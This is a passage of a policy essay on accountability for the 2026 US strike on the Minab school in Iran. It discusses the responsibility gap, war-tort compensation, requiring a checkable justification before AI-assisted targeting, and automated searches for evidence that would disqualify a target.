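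In *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, Bo (2026) argues that a gross failure to verify can itself be evidence of intent or recklessness. Bo considers the failure at Minab so apparent that it would be hard to argue the planners had not at least consciously accepted the risk. That inference goes too far, because a playground that is obvious in a recent image proves little about whether someone who never opened the image consciously accepted the risk. It is, however, strong evidence that nobody took all feasible precautions.

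*Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026) objects that critics are alleging war crimes without key facts. It cites Admiral Cooper's testimony that the building stood on an active Iranian cruise missile base. The objection is fair on criminal guilt but weaker on whether the attackers took enough precautions, since commercial images showed that the school was walled off from the base. In April, more than 100 US-based experts on international law drew a similar distinction, saying that the strike likely broke the law of war and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

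Bo warns that AI could make recklessness harder to prove because investigators may be unable to trace how a system produced a recommendation. Bo also argues that planners breach the duty to take precautions if they fail to configure such a system to check the age of its data. That argument assumes the system could make this check, but Palantir reportedly added a check for disqualifying evidence only after the strike.

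The White House replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the United States had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council. Neither response addressed the evidence about the school. In June, President Trump had said nobody attacked the school on purpose, but the mission based its finding on recklessness, which doesn't require purpose.

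Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission also called for full compensation for the victims. The American government had not answered the mission's requests for information and meetings. Members of Congress are trying to obtain the Pentagon's own findings through the annual defence bill. According to The Straits Times, the House version would require the Pentagon to give a committee its Minab report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could postpone that deadline by continuing to describe the investigation as ongoing.

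### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that when a learning machine kills the wrong person, there may be nobody who deserves the blame, however good the courts are. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control its behaviour.
2. Engineers who write every rule of a program can do this, but a machine that learns from examples can acquire rules that nobody chose or can predict.
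3. The people who operate the machine can't predict those rules either.
4. Some of the harm that learning machines cause is therefore harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and argues that none of the three candidates can be. The programmers can't foresee all the weapon's choices, and may have warned buyers that it could choose wrongly. Blaming the commander who sent it out is unfair if the weapon truly makes its own choices. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is wrong.

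His argument is about weapons so autonomous that nobody's orders determine whom they attack. It doesn't fit the strike on the pipe truck, where three people could have objected before the missile was launched.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich disputes the claim that commanders lack control. A commander can decide whether to use the weapon. If the colonel sent an autonomous weapon after all 244 vehicles that the classifier flagged, he couldn't predict what it would do to any particular truck, but he could predict that about 199 of the 244 would be harmless. Not knowing which ones doesn't excuse him. Sparrow would probably answer that this holds the commander responsible for choices he didn't make. That objection is unconvincing when the commander knew the odds. It is stronger if nobody had measured them, or if the company had told the colonel only that its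 classifier was 98% accurate.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), Marcus Schulzke argues that developers and military superiors share responsibility according to how much control they have over a weapon's behavior. This fits the pipe-truck strike well, since the engineer, the analyst and the colonel each contributed to it. But if each person's lapse was small, none of them may deserve serious blame. A civil jury can assign a company part of the fault, as one did when it found Tesla 33% responsible, but a criminal court can't divide guilt for a killing by percentage.

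Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He points out that holding someone responsible can include demanding an explanation or requiring changes, which remain possible when blame would be unfair. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the more important question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly. On their approach, a weapon could meet a demanding safety standard and still kill a civilian without anyone being at fault. That is plausible, but it offers little to the driver's family, whose loss is the same whether or not anyone is at fault.

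None of the known cases clearly shows the responsibility gap Sparrow describes. At Minab, identifiable people kept the database, set the schedule and approved the target. Outsiders can't judge how much blame each deserves because the Pentagon has not published what they did.

Blame can also settle too quickly on the nearest human operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this operator to the part of a car built to collapse in a crash and protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, for instance, prosecutors charged only the woman behind the wheel.

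The analyst who confirmed the launcher label is in a similar position. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) calls this "accountability by default", because the entire burden falls on the final operator. So far, however, the American military has rarely scapegoated its operators. After Iran Air 655 and Kabul, it protected them along with everyone else involved.

### War torts and compensation

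In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Rebecca Crootof argued that states should be strictly liable when autonomous weapons cause serious violations of the law of war, meaning that they must pay however careful they were. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. In *War Torts* (2022), she extended the idea to civilian harm in armed conflict generally, whether or not the attack was lawful.

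The broader version would suit the driver's family much better. They would have to show that a missile from that state killed him and that he was a civilian, but not what the analyst believed or how the classifier worked. Under the 2016 version they would first have to prove that the weapon was autonomous, which it was not, because people approved the strike. A rule limited to autonomous weapons would also encourage states to avoid liability by keeping someone in place to press "confirm".

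States have accepted strict liability before. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite causes on the ground, regardless of fault. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and received C$3 million. But wars harm civilians far more often than satellites cause damage on the ground. The states that fight most would pay the most under Crootof's scheme, so they have the least reason to join it.

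Liability could also change how armies check their targets. Suppose an extra check costs $50,000 per strike and lowers the share of wrongful strikes from 5% to 2%. If the state must pay $3 million in compensation for each wrongful strike, the check saves an average of $90,000 per strike, which is more than it costs. If the state pays only $20,000, the check saves just $600. A rich state might treat even the higher sum as the price of a quick campaign, so compensation can't replace criminal law for deliberate or reckless attacks.

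The United States already makes some payments without admitting fault. After the Kabul strike, it offered Zemari Ahmadi's relatives condolence payments and help leaving Afghanistan. Victims have no right to such payments, for which Congress authorised up to $3 million a year in 2019. Divided among the 156 deaths counted by Minab's prosecutor, a full year's money would provide about $19,000 per death, far less than the Iran Air families received in 1996. Just Security warns that announcing payments publicly can endanger the recipients, which is a concern for families living under a government at war with the United States.

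Compensation without fault has a further drawback. If nobody has to prove why the strike went wrong, nobody may find out, and the classifier may go on labelling pipe trucks as launchers. One way to reduce that risk is to name an owner for each stage in advance. The Cove proposes unit procedures that specify who has the authority to flag suspect training data and who convenes the review after a strike. For the launcher classifier, the list might look like this:

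| Stage | Owner | What the owner must answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The company's head of engineering | Known gaps in the pictures, and whether the army was told |
| Testing | The army's test director | Precision in the region where the army uses the software |
| Target file | The senior intelligence officer | The age and source of each fact |
| Review | The unit's commander | Whether analysts have enough time and independent information |
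| Strike | The colonel | The decision to fire |

The duty should belong to the post as well as the person who holds it, so that someone still answers for the training data after the original engineer has left. If the target file at Minab had had an owner, that person would have been an obvious one to receive the 2019 note about the school. Each owner also needs the power to delay a strike or withdraw the software, because otherwise they would only be another person to blame. Naming owners would not help the driver's family in an American court, since the government would still be immune.

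An article in Foreign Policy In Focus proposes that, after credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military should have to suspend the system in comparable missions, let independent reviewers examine the data and approvals, and publicly explain the system's role, even if no culprit has been found. The House defence bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences targeting, but it contains no automatic pause. According to the article, Maven supported almost all of the American strikes in Iran, so commanders would resist suspending it across a whole campaign. After Minab, a narrower rule could have paused pre-planned strikes on fixed sites until staff had checked each remaining target against recent images.

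## When should justification be required before acting?

Pausing strikes after Minab might have protected people near other targets, but it would have come too late for the pupils at the school. To protect them, someone would have had to check before the launch whether the building was still a military site. One possible rule would require such a check before every strike, so that nobody could act on a label without evidence that acting was right in that case. The law of war already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it does not specify what evidence they must have when they decide.

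### The case for requiring it every time

A missile strike can't be undone. If an analyst holds fire on a truck suspected of being a missile launcher and later learns that it was one, the army may get another chance to destroy it. But if she approves the strike and later learns that the truck was carrying drainage pipes, it is too late to help the driver.

A high probability can also not be enough to justify acting against a particular person. In a well-known puzzle in legal philosophy, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. Each spectator is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in, and civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not. Yet few people think the organisers should win a case against a spectator on that figure alone. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, point out that the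 headcount would be the same even if this spectator had paid. By contrast, a guard who testified that he saw the spectator climb the fence would probably not have said so if the spectator had bought a ticket.

A classifier's score is better evidence than a headcount because it depends on the image of the particular truck. But the score would probably be 0.93 whether the truck carried rocket tubes or drainpipes, while a patrol that inspected the load would report something different in each case. An analyst who had to justify the strike would need evidence like the patrol's report.

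When software labels a truck as a target, the driver can't contest the label because he doesn't know about it. Evidence in his favour will be considered only if the people planning the attack look for it. By contrast, Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested for theft after a false face match, could deny the accusation and later sue.

In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks that June, Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, which goes further than requiring justification. Before lifting it, states would have to make the systems predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, keep their speed and scale within what users can follow, and ensure that people make life-and-death decisions deliberately and with adequate information. The briefing doesn't propose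 a written justification for every strike.

The scope of the moratorium depends on how "basis" is interpreted. If a classifier flags a truck and a patrol then watches soldiers load rockets onto it, the patrol's report is arguably the basis for the strike. On that reading, armies could keep using software to search, provided they justified each attack with other evidence. A broader reading would rule out the search too, and armies would miss some launchers that only the software finds.

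### The case against

Checking takes time, and real targets can use that time to fire or escape. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), by US Army officer Matthew Fecteau, gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove away before American forces could strike. One Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia.

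The Scud hunt also shows the risk of acting quickly on a resemblance. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study commissioned by the US Air Force, found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any launchers rather than decoys, trucks and other objects that looked like them.

The harm from a delay depends on how quickly the targets disappear. The launcher classifier flagged 244 vehicles, of which 45 were launchers. If a check takes ten minutes and 3% of launchers fire or escape in that time, checking every vehicle would let one or two launchers fire or escape and could spare most of the 199 harmless vehicles. If half of the launchers fire or escape, that number rises to 22 or 23, and each might kill people in a town. The objection is then much stronger, although attacking at once would still mean hitting 199 vehicles that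 were never a threat.

In missile defence there may be no time for justification before acting. An anti-ship missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears on radar 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that an Iranian drone killed six US Army reservists at a command post in Kuwait on 1 March 2026. Nobody had detected the drone, so a justification rule would not have changed the outcome, but a rule that delayed the defence against a detected drone could have the same result.

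People can give reasons for a strike and still be mistaken. The staff behind the 2021 Kabul strike could have written several pages of reasons for attacking Zemari Ahmadi's car. Requiring them to do so would not have changed the target unless they also had to look for an innocent explanation.

The hardest objection to answer is that a proven record can be better evidence than a stated reason. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, while some plausible medical theories supported useless or harmful treatments. He concludes that careful testing of a medical AI's accuracy can matter more than an explanation of its output. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek similarly argue in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people can justifiably trust a computer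 simulation whose steps nobody can follow if they have good reason to think it reliable, such as validation against known results and a history of success.

These arguments work well against requiring software to explain its outputs, but less well against requiring evidence about the individual case, because someone still has to establish that this truck falls within the tested conditions. With a well-tested system, this check may take only seconds.

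Armed forces also lack much of the feedback that makes medicine's track record trustworthy. Researchers in a drug trial find out what happened to the patients, but often nobody inspects the wreck after a strike on a truck. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, says that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered a full intelligence review even of the Minab strike. Cohen's sources said the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always carries out such a review after a noteworthy strike, but a US official replied that the Pentagon's separate investigation was meant to replace it. Either way, an army that doesn't find out what it hit can't cite its record as a reason to skip the check before a strike. A patient also usually agrees to the treatment and stands to benefit from it, but the truck driver does neither.

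Küsters and Conradie warn that restrictions only Western armies accept could put those armies at a disadvantage without protecting civilians elsewhere, so they would pair such restrictions with international commitments that other states can verify. This possible disadvantage is a good reason to be cautious about rules that slow down a defence, but a weaker reason to skip checks on planned attacks, because a missile that hits a truck full of pipes leaves the enemy's launchers intact.

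### A requirement that varies with the case

A graded standard would require more evidence when there is more time, the action is hard to reverse, civilians may be present, or the target is a type of object that civilians also use. A single standard would be either too slow for an incoming missile or too lax for a building that has stood in the same place for decades.

The grade should depend on the proposed action as well as the label. An 18% chance that a truck is a launcher is a good reason to point a second camera at it. It might justify stopping the truck at a checkpoint, but not firing a missile. The gun alert at Kenwood High School was a reason to look more closely at the picture, but once the safety office had cancelled the alert, it was a poor reason to send armed officers.

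Of the four factors, time is the easiest to manipulate, since a commander who wants a lighter check can set a tighter deadline. Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker who creates time pressure by choosing a fast AI-enabled method can't use that pressure to excuse a failure to take precautions. Its briefing mentions ASGARD, a British prototype that officials said cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. A crew that finds a launcher in minutes could spend the time saved on verification.

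A graded rule could therefore accept a deadline as a reason for fewer checks only when the enemy imposes it, for example by preparing to fire. A strict version would ignore the military value of surprise. Although a naval base can't move, its boats can leave once the first bomb has fallen. Planners who want surprise can still choose a date that allows time for the checks, or leave unchecked sites out of the first wave.

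A crew should still take civilians into account when time is short. If it has no time to find out who is near a target, it should hold fire unless letting the target go would probably lead to more deaths than the strike. Even then, the law forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive.

### Four cases

For an incoming missile, people have to do most of the justifying in advance. Before a navy switches on an automatic gun, it should have tested whether the software can tell missiles from the aircraft likely to be in that airspace, and set the criteria to match the threats there. In the last 50 seconds, the system then only has to check that the object's speed, height and course fit. The advance approval should lapse when the traffic changes, such as when friendly jets begin returning overhead. A Patriot battery shot down a returning British Tornado in 2003. The crew might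 let the gun fire on a doubtful object by default over a closed stretch of sea, but not near an airport, where the same radar track might be an airliner.

A vehicle in a village calls for much more evidence, because civilians drive trucks and live beside the road. Suppose a classifier labels a parked truck "rocket launcher". The analyst should have evidence from a source other than the picture, confirmation that this evidence concerns the same truck and not a similar one, and a view of the people nearby that is only minutes old. If the crew raises a launch rail towards a town, she has less time but better evidence, since few trucks carrying pipes do that. Urgency and evidence often increase together, which eases the conflict between speed and justification. There are exceptions, such as a crane lifting pipes, which could look like a launch rail for a few seconds.

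Skipping the check is hardest to excuse when the target is a building on an old list, because the building doesn't move, its use can change completely, and the attacker usually chooses when to strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers of the Minab site would have had little reason to doubt the outdated entry unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. But the age of an entry is itself a reason to make that comparison. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and higher-threat sites first and hadn't reached every fixed site before the war began.

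That order made sense for finding dangerous weapons, but it did not justify striking the fixed sites that analysts hadn't checked. If comparing images and searching public maps took half an hour per site, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or ten hours each for 50 analysts. At the campaign's average pace of about 340 targets a day, about 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts could keep up. The half-hour is a guess, difficult sites would take longer, and trained targeting staff are scarce. Still, the effort looks small for a force with more than 100,000 Maven users.

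Analysts need the most independent evidence when software flags a person from data patterns. If it marks a man because his calls and contacts resemble a militant's, more phone records add little, since a civil-defence worker's might look the same. The analyst needs evidence of what the man does, such as a witness who has seen him serving in an armed unit, and recent confirmation of his identity and location. There is usually time to check, because a man asleep at home is seldom about to attack. Lavender's reviewers reportedly spent little time checking, and Human Rights Watch cites one who compared himself to a rubber stamp.

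After a face match, Detroit police must have independent evidence against a suspect before they even put his photograph in a line-up. Under the law of war, unlike criminal law, an army may attack an enemy soldier for being a soldier and doesn't have to prove a crime, so it is all the more important to establish that the target is a soldier. If doubt remains, the attacker must legally treat him as a civilian.

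### What the record should contain

A usable requirement would produce a short record that another person could check. The example below is for the Minab school. Staff could have completed it before the strike using information that, according to later reports, already existed.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Iran's Revolutionary Guard is using this building for military purposes today |
| Independent evidence and its date | A database entry that is years old, with no recent source to support it |
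| Search for contrary evidence | Images from 2017 and 2018 show a dividing wall, a separate entrance and a football pitch; an analyst noted changes in 2019; public information shows a school |
| Default if doubt remains | Keep the building off the strike list until someone resolves the conflict |
| Named approver | The senior officer who has read the entries above |
| Preserved record | A locked copy of these entries, every warning that staff saw, and the name of anyone who overrode one |

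The claim about a target has to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. An analyst knows what to look for when the claim is "using this building for military purposes today", but "Revolutionary Guard facility" only names a category. Each piece of evidence also needs an expiry date that depends on how quickly the facts change. A report that soldiers loaded rockets onto a truck may be out of date within an hour, while an image of an airfield's runway may stay useful for months.

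Some of these parts reportedly existed before the Minab strike. Harici, a Turkish news site relaying CNN's account, reports that a senior officer had to approve each target before it joined a strike list, and that the target-development system displayed warnings about obsolete intelligence. Cohen's sources say senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". If so, the process had approvers and warnings but no effective default, so a target could stay on the list while a warning went unanswered.

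CNN's account is hard to reconcile with what officials told Bloomberg, which was that Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. People who had already seen a warning would not have needed one from Maven. The two accounts may describe different people or programs, and all the sources are anonymous. The Pentagon could settle the matter by publishing which warnings appeared on the Minab file and who dismissed them.

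The record should also stay open after approval. In July 2026 Senator Kaine's office (2026) published a letter asking the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what procedures exist for reviewing it afterwards. In a working system, the 2019 note about Minab would have gone into the same record as the claim and suspended any approval until someone answered it. Assaad and Dorsey want such auditability at every stage, from developing a target to assessing the strike.

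Nobody has time to write a justification before a weapon fires at an incoming missile. But the weapon can store the radar track, its settings and the name of the person who switched it on, and investigators can read these records afterwards.

### How it could become form-filling

The easiest way to complete the record is to write "none found" under contrary evidence. A language model can do this for every target in sentences that read well, and even honest written reasons haven't been shown to stop people following bad advice. The shortcut is more tempting when there are many targets, since one officer approving 340 in a 12-hour shift would have just over two minutes for each. Fecteau thinks human judgement is still central to American targeting, but warns that recommendations can come to seem certain and that operators may end up confirming the software's logic without challenging it.

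A record is harder to fake if it lists the places searched, the date of each source and what the analyst saw. An auditor can then repeat the searches for a random sample of records without seeing the original answers. If the auditor finds a school, clinic or market in 3 of 100 records marked "none found", the armed force knows that its checks are failing, and it can learn this before the strikes if the audit happens early enough. The force can also count how often reviewers removed a target. If they never removed one across thousands of records based on ten-year-old intelligence, they were probably not checking.

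Records are also of little use if the people who need them can't read them. According to Cohen's sources, Centcom allowed only a few officers to see what investigators had learned from interviews about the Minab strike, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used it to avoid mistakes. The same sources said leaders wanted to avoid another unwelcome assessment. A year earlier, the Defense Intelligence Agency had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and its director later lost his job. Analysts who expect similar treatment have a reason to write "none found" even when they have found something.

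### Automated searches for disqualifying evidence

Software could do part of the search for reasons to reject a target. After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays Bloomberg's report. The functions also flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A single unnamed person familiar with the matter said they had already found some anomalies, but the report doesn't mention how many were real or how many bad targets the software missed.

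A search for reasons not to attack can tolerate far more false alarms than a search for targets, because a false alarm only leads to another check. Suppose 5 of 1,000 target entries are wrong, and the software flags 4 of them along with 5% of the 995 correct ones, about 54 entries in all. Only 7% of its warnings are right. That error rate would be disastrous in a program that picks targets, but here it means 54 extra checks, or 27 hours of work at half an hour each. If the reviewers recognise the four bad entries, one remains among about 996 targets, down from one in 200.

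Those gains disappear if commanders can dismiss the warnings in a hurry, or if analysts treat a target without a warning as cleared. The software should therefore display what it searched, for example "No school found on public maps or in images from last week". An enemy could mark an arms depot as a school on a public map, so a warning should hold the target for a person to examine rather than delete it automatically.

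The search also has to extend beyond the target file. The 2019 note about Minab never reached that file, so software that looked for contradictions only within the file might have found none. The Pentagon could test the new functions by running them on the Minab file as it stood on 27 February 2026, the day before the strike, and on the files of other buildings known to have changed use. It would then need to run them on sites whose changes Palantir's engineers didn't know about, since the engineers may have designed the functions with Minab in mind.
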